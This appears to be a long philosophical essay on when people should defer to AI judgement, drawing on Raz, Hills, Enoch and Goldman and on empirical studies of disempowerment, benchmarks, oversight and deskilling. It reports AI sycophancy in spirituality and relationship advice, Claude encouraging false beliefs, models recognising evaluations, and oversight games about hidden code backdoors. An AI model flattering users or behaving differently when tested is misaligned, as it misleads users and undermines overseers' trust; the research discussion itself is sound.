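Some religious traditions hold that faith requires the believer's own assent, and others treat submission to a teacher as a virtue, so Raz's remark about cultures applies to religion too. Drafting prayers is the least troubling help an AI system could give here, because people have prayed in words that someone else wrote for as long as there have been liturgies. Letting the system decide what to believe would be strange in any tradition. A person can obey an instruction to attend a service, but can't believe in God because an AI system selected that belief, unless they also think the system knows something about God.

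Advice is harder to assess for religious convictions than for careers because it affects the conviction directly. In a keynote lecture on AI at the University of Oxford, the philosopher Philipp Koralus argued that when another person's questions change someone's views in a well-conducted philosophical discussion, the new views are still their own. He contrasted this with turning on an "autocomplete for life", where what looks like a person's judgement no longer is. In his view, a philosopher differs from a sophist in whether the conversation aims at the truth, so no list of questions can distinguish them.

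By that standard, many conversations with chatbots about religion are not well conducted. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's findings on how people ask Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. A user who gets sycophantic agreement may feel they have deferred to a better judge, but they have only heard their own opinion repeated with more confidence.

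### Moral judgement and Hills's case against trust

Moral questions are the most disputed case. The standard example comes from the philosopher Alison Hills, and Sliwa repeats it. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many philosophers find this troubling, though they would not mind if Eleanor had asked her friend about tax.

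Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, her survey of the debate, explains the difference by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. If her friend is right, Eleanor may well know that eating meat is wrong. To understand why it is wrong, she would need to grasp the reasons, which Hills treats as a set of abilities. Eleanor would have to be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and find the reasons when given the conclusion. She would also have to be able to do the last two in cases that are similar but not identical. With only her friend's word to go on, she couldn't work out whether eating oysters is wrong too. These abilities come through practice, as swimming does, so her friend can't give them to her by telling her the answer.

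Hills argues that understanding matters because it enables people to judge new cases correctly and because it is part of acting well. The first is much the same reason parents have for letting children choose. On the second, Hills holds that an action has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right has done the right thing, and perhaps meant well, but he didn't do it because of whatever makes cheating wrong. The abstract of *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her contrast between being one's own moral compass and merely "having access to a moral compass", which a person with a morally reliable chatbot would have.

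Hills thinks a virtuous person will talk through a moral problem and assess what others say, since that is a way of using moral understanding. She objects to what she calls pure moral testimony, in which the hearer simply trusts a verdict given without reasons. But she accepts that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, just as someone who can't stop after one glass of wine shouldn't try to drink as a temperate person does. One of her examples, from Karen Jones, is Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. He ought to believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist, even when he can't see it. So Hills thinks trusting moral testimony is usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable.

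Others doubt even this. Sliwa suggests that some of the examples seem disturbing only because the person in them doesn't know something basic, such as whether it is wrong to kill the innocent, and that trusting a reliable person is a good way to cure that ignorance. Julia Markovits, whose disagreement Hills reports, thinks that acting on testimony can have moral worth. A patient who takes a medicine because a doctor with good evidence recommended it seems to act for a good reason, and Markovits sees no reason why moral advice should be different. In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) accepts a moderate version of the worry about moral testimony but argues that all the leading explanations of it, including the one based on understanding, fail. She offers a new one.

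### Enoch's defence of moral deference

Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people are sometimes morally required to defer. Suppose Ruth's father has dementia and asks every evening where his wife is. She died two years ago, and Ruth isn't sure whether to tell him the truth. Ruth gets questions like this right seven times in ten, and a friend who spent thirty years as a hospice nurse gets them right nine times in ten. Ruth therefore has a 30% chance of wronging her father if she decides alone, and a 10% chance if she does as her friend says. Enoch holds that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so Ruth should defer. He thinks that doing so can even be admirable.

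Enoch also tries to explain why deference still seems "fishy". Moral judgements usually go with emotions about the particular things that are good or bad. Ruth should be moved by her father's distress. If she has only her friend's verdict, she can care only about avoiding wrongdoing, whatever makes it wrong. Enoch thinks the same discomfort arises with any evidence that shows that something is wrong but not why, and with judgements outside morality.

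Hills could reply that other things aren't equal, because Ruth gives up a chance to understand and to act for the right reasons. That is true, but her father would suffer from the mistakes she made while gaining that understanding. It is hard to justify tripling his risk of being wronged so that her decision can have more moral worth. Moral decisions differ in this way from Raz's marriage case, where bad choices mostly harm the people who value having chosen. When a decision mainly affects someone else, the independence condition gives the decider much weaker protection.

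Ruth can also follow her friend's advice tonight and keep asking herself why it was right, because Raz allowed people to think what they like about a directive as long as they act on it. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), makes a related point against Hills. It grants that testimony gives people knowledge at best, but denies that they would do better, even at understanding, by disregarding testimony they know to be reliable. Ruth wouldn't understand her father's situation any better if she ignored what the nurse told her.

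### Would a morally reliable AI change the answer?

Suppose an AI system were shown to judge questions like Ruth's at least as well as the nurse does. People ordinarily resist moral testimony partly because there are no accredited moral experts and it is hard to know whom to trust, and that part of their resistance would disappear. But Hills points out that people also think it is important to consider the matter themselves, and they would still think so even if a perfect expert were available.

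The system would weaken one of Hills's reasons for valuing understanding. Eleanor needs to be able to judge new cases mainly because her friend won't always be there, but she could ask a chatbot whenever she was offered oysters. She would still need some moral understanding, because an adviser answers the questions people bring to it, and someone with little understanding may not notice that there is a question. Ruth knows she has a problem only because lying to her father already troubles her.

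The system could also explain its verdicts at any length, answer objections, and try out variations on the case. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that people simply defer to from cooperative testimony, and argues that cooperative testimony can be a source of moral understanding. If Ruth used the system this way, even Hills should have little to object to, since her complaint was about verdicts given without reasons. Users would then rely on pure moral testimony mostly out of haste, because they could always ask for the reasons.

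Relying on an AI is worse for moral worth than relying on a person. When Ruth relies on the nurse, Hills can say that the nurse deserves the moral credit for seeing what the situation called for. If Ruth relies on an AI system that has no concern for anyone, her father gets the right treatment, but perhaps nobody has acted for the right reasons, except that Ruth wished to do right by him. That wish seems worth a good deal, more than Hills allows.

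Ruth should therefore probably follow a reliable AI system when she has to act, the mistake would hurt someone else, and she has reason to think the system judges better than she does. The case for deferring is weaker for a question like whether to eat meat, whose answer she will live by for years. She has time to work through the reasons, and a belief she can't explain will give her little help with the next question, so advice with reasons suits her better here than a verdict.

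### How often people hand these matters over

The best evidence on how often people do this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by two researchers at Anthropic and two outside it. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise common patterns. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

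Sharma and colleagues counted people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs were inaccurate, their value judgements were not authentically their own, or their actions went against their values. People's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers rated the potential for disempowerment. A conversation had potential for value judgement distortion if the user delegated moral judgements to the AI, and for action distortion if the user delegated decisions or actions that depended on their values. The researchers stress that deference isn't disempowering in itself, and give the example of children who follow their parents' guidance.

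The ratings are therefore closer to a measure of people handing decisions over to AI than of harm. Severe potential for value judgement distortion appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and severe potential for action distortion in about 1 in 6,000. Including moderate cases raises the totals to 7,883 conversations for value judgements (about 1 in 190) and 13,172 for actions (about 1 in 110).

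These averages include many conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of the sample and had very low rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, including cases where Claude encouraged false beliefs. The figure was about 5% each for health and for society and culture. So most people who discussed personal matters with Claude did not hand over their judgement to this degree, at least within one conversation.

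People who let Claude make these judgements for them were seldom pushed into it. They asked questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and Claude answered. The most common form of value judgement distortion was a verdict on somebody's character, often a partner whom Claude called manipulative or toxic. The most common form of action distortion was a complete script, most often for a personal relationship. Some users came back dozens of times to ask what message to send next to someone they were dating.

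In about 50 instances, users sent a message that Claude had written or coached, typically to a partner, former partner or relative, and then regretted it. The researchers' summary of these cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me". These users experienced the problem with drafted apologies as senders. Overall, signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

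The study also covers only one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone consults Claude about everything. The classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard here. Mild potential for value judgement distortion was about thirty times as common as severe, so a small tendency to rate conversations one level too high could considerably inflate the rarer categories. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

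They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year but stayed below 10%. They couldn't tell whether the models, the users, or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. Users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than average, but ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's words or judgements against their own values. Approval at the time is therefore a poor guide to which decisions people will wish they had made themselves.

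## How can a person know that an AI is the better judge?

Users' approval is a poor guide to which AI systems they should follow, so they need another way to find out which ones judge better than they do. Under Raz's knowability condition, a party has authority over people only if they can know that it meets the normal justification and independence conditions. He reasoned that without reliable beliefs about who has authority, people would obey haphazardly and couldn't reliably benefit from it.

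Suppose Leila answers 75% of her tax questions correctly by herself. She can consult two chatbots. One is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, but she can't tell which is which. If she picks one at random and follows it, she can expect to be right 70% of the time, so she would do better alone. The more accurate chatbot could help her, but only if she could identify it.

For Raz, something is knowable if a reasonable inquiry would reveal it, even if the person hasn't carried out that inquiry. How much inquiry is reasonable depends on what is at stake. Leila should look into a chatbot more carefully if it handles her tax return than if it suggests recipes.

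### Must the person believe it?

Kirby finds two requirements in this condition. Subjects must believe that the authority meets Raz's other conditions, if only in the sense that they would agree if asked, and they must be able to justify this belief by inquiring. But Raz seems to drop the requirement of belief in *Disagreement in Politics* (1998), where he defends the authority of governments over citizens who sincerely reject the sound principles behind their constitutions. He remarks that other people think governments have authority partly because governments need to control Nazis and religious extremists. If authority depended on belief, governments would have no authority over committed Nazis.

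Raz suggested that people of normal capacities can in principle see that a sound principle is justified, even if they never do. Kirby doubts that "in principle" means anything useful here. Suppose that Robert Nozick's libertarian theory of the state were true, and that his opponent John Rawls studied it at length and still couldn't accept it. Rawls might have accepted it if he had started with different beliefs, but Kirby replies that a dog might accept it too if it were a libertarian philosopher. Kirby concludes that Raz must either require people to believe that an authority is justified, which lets them always use their own judgement about whom to follow but costs governments their authority over many dissenters, or drop that requirement and accept that people under authority may not be acting on their own judgement.

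Whether an authority's legitimacy should depend on people believing it is the better judge is easier to decide for AI systems. Raz had a reason not to require this belief, because governments have to control people who reject them. Nobody needs a diagnostic chatbot to do that, so little is lost by requiring the belief. When a tax office imposes an AI's decisions on people who distrust the AI, the authority at issue is the tax office's.

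### Placani's three problems

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, argues that people often can't know whether a party meets Raz's conditions. One of her objections uses Raz's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means acting on the assumption that it is true. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone believes that a tall ladder is stable but won't rely on it until they have checked. People can also accept what they don't believe, as scientists do when they work with a theory they think is false. Placani argues that the normal justification condition supports only acceptance. If people do better by treating a party's directives as binding, they have a reason to act as if the party had authority, but not evidence that it does.

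Raz has a good reply, since on his theory having authority normally consists in meeting the conditions, so evidence that a party meets them is evidence of its authority. But Placani's distinction fits how people often have to start with AI. A hospital might follow a diagnostic system's advice for six months, with doctors checking the results, to find out whether it is as good as its makers claim. The hospital accepts the system during the trial and comes to believe in it only afterwards, if at all.

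Drawing on the philosopher Ulrike Heuer, Placani also says that a false belief in an authority can explain what someone did, and perhaps excuse it, but can't justify it. A patient who follows a bad chatbot because its makers faked its test results has an excuse, but the chatbot never had authority over them.

Her next objection concerns Raz's concession that some values are incommensurable. If these values leave it undetermined whether Priya's school may choose her subjects, no inquiry can settle the question. Testing the school's AI system more thoroughly would not help, because its accuracy was never in doubt.

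Placani's final objection is that Raz never fully explained what he called "right reason", although people need some idea of it to check whether an authority brings them closer to it. Her example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who wonders whether the board's rules are good for the club can't tell from the ban which considerations the board took into account or how much weight it gave them. Members may also disagree about what a well-run club is.

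This objection affects some AI systems much more than others. When an AI predicts that a gearbox will fail within a year, its users can agree a year later on whether it was right, even if they disagree about almost everything else. But if the yacht club asked an AI which rules would be best for the club, the members might never agree on whether its answer was good.

### The novice and the experts

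The problem of recognising a better judge is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether one man can tell if another really is a doctor or is only pretending. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and can't assess the subject. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman thought that novices could have five kinds of evidence:

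- the arguments that the experts give
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Suppose Tom's pharmacist tells him he can safely take a herbal remedy with his blood pressure tablets, and a chatbot tells him he can't. Tom is in the position of Goldman's novice, except that one of the experts is a machine.

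### Arguments and visible reasoning

If the chatbot's argument is about liver enzymes, Tom can't check it. Goldman calls such claims esoteric and contrasts them with exoteric claims, which a novice can check. He thinks a novice might still learn something indirectly from watching two experts argue. If the chatbot answered every point the pharmacist made, and the pharmacist couldn't answer the chatbot's, Tom would have some reason to think the chatbot was the better judge. Goldman warns that speed and smoothness are poor signs of knowledge because they can also come from skill in debating.

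Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that even the indirect method works. He says that in public arguments about climate change, we should expect well-prepared debaters to outshine experts who aren't also skilled at debating. Chatbots make this problem worse because they can produce a fluent reply on any subject within seconds, true or not.

Many AI systems now also display something that looks like their reasoning. Before answering, they generate text called a chain of thought, which often makes the answer more accurate. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing this text encourages users to defer for bad reasons. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" suggest a person thinking. Users often see only a summary written by a smaller model, or a label such as "evaluating",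 and even the full text may not reflect how the system reached its answer.

Lack and colleagues argue that visible reasoning makes an AI seem like the kind of thing that could judge, and that users defer when they also believe it judges better than they do. They don't claim that seeming human is enough, and they point out that everyone agrees humans can think, yet there are many humans nobody would ask to calculate a dose of medicine. Their argument is conceptual and they don't test it in a trial, but they cite earlier evidence that explanations can increase trust even when their content is random.

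They conclude that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking AI systems for their reasons. That goes too far, because some of the reasons are exoteric, meaning that a layperson can check them. If a chatbot tells a tenant that she is entitled to her deposit because of clause 14 of her lease, she can read clause 14 and get direct evidence for the conclusion. It then doesn't matter whether the explanation describes how the chatbot reached that conclusion. The reasons mislead her only if she takes their style as evidence that the chatbot is competent.

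### Agreement, credentials and interests

Tom might ask a second chatbot. How much its agreement should reassure him depends on how likely it would be to agree if the first one were wrong. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Let X and Y stand for two sources each saying that a claim is true. The strength of their combined evidence is

P(X and Y | true) / P(X and Y | false) = [P(X | true) / P(X | false)] × [P(Y | X, true) / P(Y | X, false)]

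The last fraction measures how much the second source adds. Suppose Tom starts with no idea whether the remedy is dangerous, and the first chatbot is right 90% of the time. Its warning should make him 90% sure that the remedy is dangerous. If the second chatbot is equally accurate and its errors are independent, its agreement should make him about 99% sure. If it agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 50% of the time when the first is wrong, he should be about 94% sure. If it is equally likely to agree in both cases, like a guru's follower, the last fraction is 1 and he should stay 90% sure.

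Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers may, for example, have chosen their guru carefully, and then their support is some evidence that he is reliable. But this doesn't help Tom much, since a second chatbot's agreement isn't based on a check of the first one's record.

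Chatbots tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were highly correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. So Tom would probably learn more from the leaflet in the box than from asking a third chatbot.

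Human experts also rely on each other, and Levy argues that novices can't tell when experts do so too much. A biologist relies on evolutionary theory that she hasn't tested, and scientists ignore some lines of research because their colleagues have abandoned them. Much of this is good practice, so an outsider needs expertise in the field to assess a charge of "groupthink".

Credentials are weaker evidence of ability in an AI than in a person. A pharmacist's degree suggests that she can read a prescription and notice that a customer looks ill, because people who can pass the exams usually can. An AI that passes the same exams may lack some of those abilities.

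As an example of how interests may affect experts' conclusions, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs. In it, 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI developers have a similar interest in the results they publish about their own products. That is a reason to give more weight to tests run by people who don't profit from the products, though it doesn't make the developers' results false.

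### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, but it is puzzling how a novice could check one. He answers that a claim only experts can judge at one time (an esoteric claim) can later become one that novices can check (an exoteric claim). In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge, even if novices have no idea how they make them.

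People often judge machines by their own experience of them. Lack and colleagues mention an AI-enabled washing machine that always underestimates how long a cycle will take. Its owner soon learns to allow for the error. Few people can check a chatbot's answers so easily, and a short record is weak evidence. If Leila checks 20 of a chatbot's tax answers and finds 18 correct, its true accuracy could easily be between 70% and 97%. If the developer then updates the model, even that evidence may be out of date.

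Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, give AI systems a much longer record. But it is hard to know what that record covers, because an AI's ability can vary a lot between tasks that seem alike. *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean et al., 2026) tested three chatbots on ten medical scenarios. Without a human user, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but recommended the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP, in only 56.3%. These were models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But someone who had seen only the first figure would probably have greatly overestimated the second, even though both came from the same scenarios.

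Test questions can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024 after software developers had screened them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Flawed tests make a model look worse than it is and leaked problems make it look better, so a reader couldn't tell whether the scores were too low or too high.

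A model may also behave differently if it can recognise a test. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a human baseline scored 0.92. This doesn't show that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test, and they would have little reason to on questions with a right answer. The concern is greater for tests of whether a model gives honest advice or follows its instructions, because good results might hold only during tests.

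Some questions have no agreed answers to test against. Nobody can work out what share of moral questions a hospice nurse gets right, for example. Examiners can use the majority opinion of experts instead, but a system that judged better than the experts would then lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. In these fields a good score shows that the AI agrees with the people who set the test, which is useful to those who already trust them.

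### What independent evaluation can supply

An independent evaluator can remove several of these problems. It can write new questions and keep them secret, test the version that people use, and report results by type of case so that users can see where the system is weak. It can also compare the system with the people who would otherwise make the decision. If a chatbot scores 80%, Leila has a reason to follow it, since she gets 75% by herself, but her accountant has no such reason if he gets 95%.

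People still have to decide whether to trust the evaluator, and Levy thinks the same is true of all evidence about experts. He argues that criteria such as Goldman's let people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but can't help someone who started by trusting the wrong sources. If Leila trusts a consumer association that has tested her washing machines accurately for years, its report on tax chatbots gives her good reason to believe that one of them judges tax questions better than she does. The same report gives no such reason to her neighbour, who thinks the association takes bribes. Raz's condition might still be met for the neighbour, because a reasonable inquiry could show that the association is honest, but only if the neighbour trusts some other source that can confirm it.

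### Can people tell when to follow AI?

Knowing that an AI is better on average doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came in decision-making tasks. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. So people used AI least well when they had most reason to defer to it. Most of these experiments used systems older than today's chatbots.

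The trial by Bean and colleagues shows that the problem persists with chatbots. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of the three chatbots or whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Participants then read a scenario, tried to name the condition, and decided what to do. Those with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some gave the chatbot too little information, and some didn't use its correct suggestions.

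This result matters for Raz's normal justification condition, which concerns how well the person does, not how well the AI does alone. A chatbot that identifies the medical condition in 95% of cases when given the whole scenario may still not help a patient who doesn't know which symptoms to mention. But the trial isn't a full test of Raz's condition, because participants could use the chatbots as they liked and hadn't set out to follow them.

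People can also follow AI too readily. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was correct throughout. The trial shows that trained experts missed some errors in a subject they knew well. But it was small, and it had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

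People may also be unable to tell afterwards whether AI has helped them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Joel Becker and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Newer tools probably do save programmers time. But these programmers had direct experience of the work and still got the direction of the effect wrong, so a user's sense that a chatbot helps is weak evidence that it does.

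### Can a weaker judge assess a stronger one?

All these methods become harder to apply as AI improves, because eventually no human evaluator will be able to check the answers. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The idea is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw in an argument might still recognise it when an opponent points it out. Debate resembles Goldman's case of a novice judging between two experts, except that the researchers choose which side each AI takes.

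Early results were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But these judges could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the stories, and the debaters could quote passages to them. Quoting a line of a proof is much less help to a judge who can't follow the proof.

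Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. Those who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides were about 10% more accurate overall than those who heard from a single AI adviser. The gain was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. Debate therefore helped even people who started with mistaken beliefs, which Levy's account gives little reason to expect.

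Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player 400 points behind can expect to score about one point in eleven. At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, but only about 10% of the time in a game where the overseer had to find a backdoor hidden in computer code. The success rates fell further for stronger systems. These are estimates from games, and real oversight could combine several methods, but they suggest that debate can extend human judgement somewhat beyond what people can check directly, though not indefinitely.

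### Is reliability without understanding enough?

Perhaps users don't need to understand a system's answers if its record is good enough. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out that people have trusted paracetamol for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. They trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Understanding a system also isn't enough to make people trust it. If a transparent system for allocating donor organs gave patients who drive red sports cars a lower chance of a transplant, people who understood it would trust it less.

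Many explanations of AI decisions also provide less understanding than they seem to. Babic and colleagues describe a common method that takes one decision, such as a bank's refusal to lend to a man called Steve, and builds a simple model that gives the same result. The bank can then tell Steve that he would have got the loan with a higher income. But the simple model fits the bank's complex one only near his case, and the same method would produce a different model for the next applicant, so Steve learns little about how the bank's system works.

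They seem right that a person can know that an AI is the better judge without knowing how it judges. Raz's condition requires no more than this, and most people know in the same way that their doctor is better at diagnosis than they are. But the comparison with paracetamol also shows what AI systems often lack. Every tablet contains the same drug, whereas a developer can change a chatbot overnight. The packet also lists the people who shouldn't take it, because researchers know enough about livers and pregnancy to predict who might be at risk. Without some understanding of why an AI succeeds, it is hard to list the cases its record doesn't cover, and users discover them only when it starts getting things wrong.

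## Does deferring to AI erode the ability to judge when to defer?

An AI can become a better judge than its user without improving, if the user gets worse. Suppose Marta decides which insurance claims her company should investigate for fraud. She is right about 80% of them, and the company's AI system is right about 75%. The AI doesn't meet Raz's normal justification condition, because Marta does better by deciding for herself. But it is quick and she is busy, so she starts routinely accepting its verdicts. After two years without practice, she would be right about only 65% of claims if she judged them alone. The AI is still right about 75%, so it now meets the condition.

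Marta used to get 800 of every 1,000 claims right, and by following the AI she now gets 750 right. On her own she would now get only 650. A manager who compared the AI with Marta as she is today would therefore credit it with 100 extra correct decisions, although the company is getting 50 more wrong than before. Her decline also lowers the standard the AI has to meet. If an update cut its accuracy to 70%, it would still do better than she would alone. And since Marta no longer practises, the gap between her and the AI may keep growing.

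### Which level of skill should count?

Raz's condition compares following the AI with not following it, which suggests that the baseline is Marta's present skill. If she stopped deferring tomorrow, she would be right 65% of the time.

On this reading, a government that closed its medical schools, so that only its officials could tell a safe drug from a dangerous one, would gain authority over people who used to manage well without it. That consequence is ugly, but those people would now be less likely to poison themselves if they followed the officials' rules. Present skill seems the right baseline for a decision that someone has to make now, however they came to be in that position.

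Raz could add that a good authority would not leave them there. His dependence thesis requires directives to be based on the subject's own reasons. Marta has reason to be good at her job, so an authority that served her reasons would sometimes leave a claim for her to judge. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) similarly contrast AI assistants, which almost always answer, with human mentors, who know when not to help.

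The 80% skill level Marta would have kept without the AI is the right baseline for judging whether her company should have introduced it, and whether another company should buy it. But Marta no longer has that skill, so we can't use that baseline to decide what she should do this afternoon.

She might be able to get it back, though, and whether she should keep deferring next year depends on how many extra mistakes she would make while relearning and how soon she would make up for them. Suppose she would return to 80% by judging 200 claims herself and finding out each time whether she was right. If she improved steadily, she would get about 145 of those claims right, compared with 150 if she had followed the AI. After that she would get 5 more right per 100 claims than by following the AI, so she would make up the loss within another 100. If she handles 1,000 claims a year, relearning is probably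 worth the effort. A colleague who handles 30 a year would need almost seven years to finish the practice and would do better to keep following the AI.

If the AI is accurate enough, Marta is right to defer to it on all three baselines. An AI that was right about 90% of claims would be more accurate than Marta at her best, so losing her skill would not make deferring a mistake. The loss could still make it harder for her to find out if the AI became less accurate.

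### Which abilities does a person need to keep?

Marta had three abilities that are easy to confuse. She could do the task, which was to judge a claim herself. She could spot a bad answer, such as a verdict that a claim was genuine when the car had been scrapped a year before the accident. And she could judge the source, by telling whether the AI was still as reliable as it used to be. People often have one of these abilities without the others. Many people who can't play the piano notice a wrong note, and someone who knows nothing about fraud can judge the AI's reliability from an auditor's report.

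The knowability condition means that a person who defers always needs some way to judge the source, but other people can do most of the judging. Being able to spot bad answers matters when occasionally overriding the AI would improve the results, as with the car dealer who can hear an engine knock, or when a single error would be disastrous. Being able to do the task matters when the AI may be unavailable. Otherwise, people can let that ability go if they don't need it to judge the source or spot bad answers.

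Judging when to defer to an AI often does depend on the user's own skill. A user could notice that the AI has become less accurate because she disagrees with it more often, but this check gets weaker as she loses skill. Suppose Marta has no other evidence about her AI, and that its errors and hers are independent. If she is right 80% of the time, she will disagree with the AI about 35% of claims when its accuracy is 75%, and about 41% if its accuracy drops to 65%. If her own accuracy has fallen to 65%, the same drop will raise the disagreement rate only from 42.5% to 45.5%, and she would need more than four times as many claims to notice the change. If she were right only half the time, she would disagree with the AI about half of the claims however accurate it was, so her disagreements would tell her nothing about it. Lange's worry that users' skills will atrophy is most serious in this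 situation.

Marta could check the AI without any skill at judging claims if she could see how the claims turned out. A driver will notice when their navigation app starts sending them to the wrong street, even if they can't read a map. But frauds the company never investigates mostly stay hidden, so the company rarely learns what the AI missed. The loop is most dangerous where results appear late or never, because users then have little to check the AI with except their own judgement, which they are losing.

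### Do experienced people lose skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the system's introduction. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

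On the days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients. This is Marta's situation in a real hospital. AI seemed to raise detection by 2.9 percentage points compared with the same doctors working unaided in the same months, but detection was 3.1 points lower than before they had used AI. Either difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that many randomised trials compare AI with doctors who use it on other days. If those doctors have become less careful, the trials exaggerate AI's benefit.

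The study was not randomised, and there are other possible explanations for the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients also differed, although the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study.

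A Norwegian trial has since found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Across the three phases, this share was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% for the six experienced doctors, and 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3% for the seven less experienced ones. The less experienced group's difference between the first and last phases almost disappeared after adjusting for which doctor did each examination.

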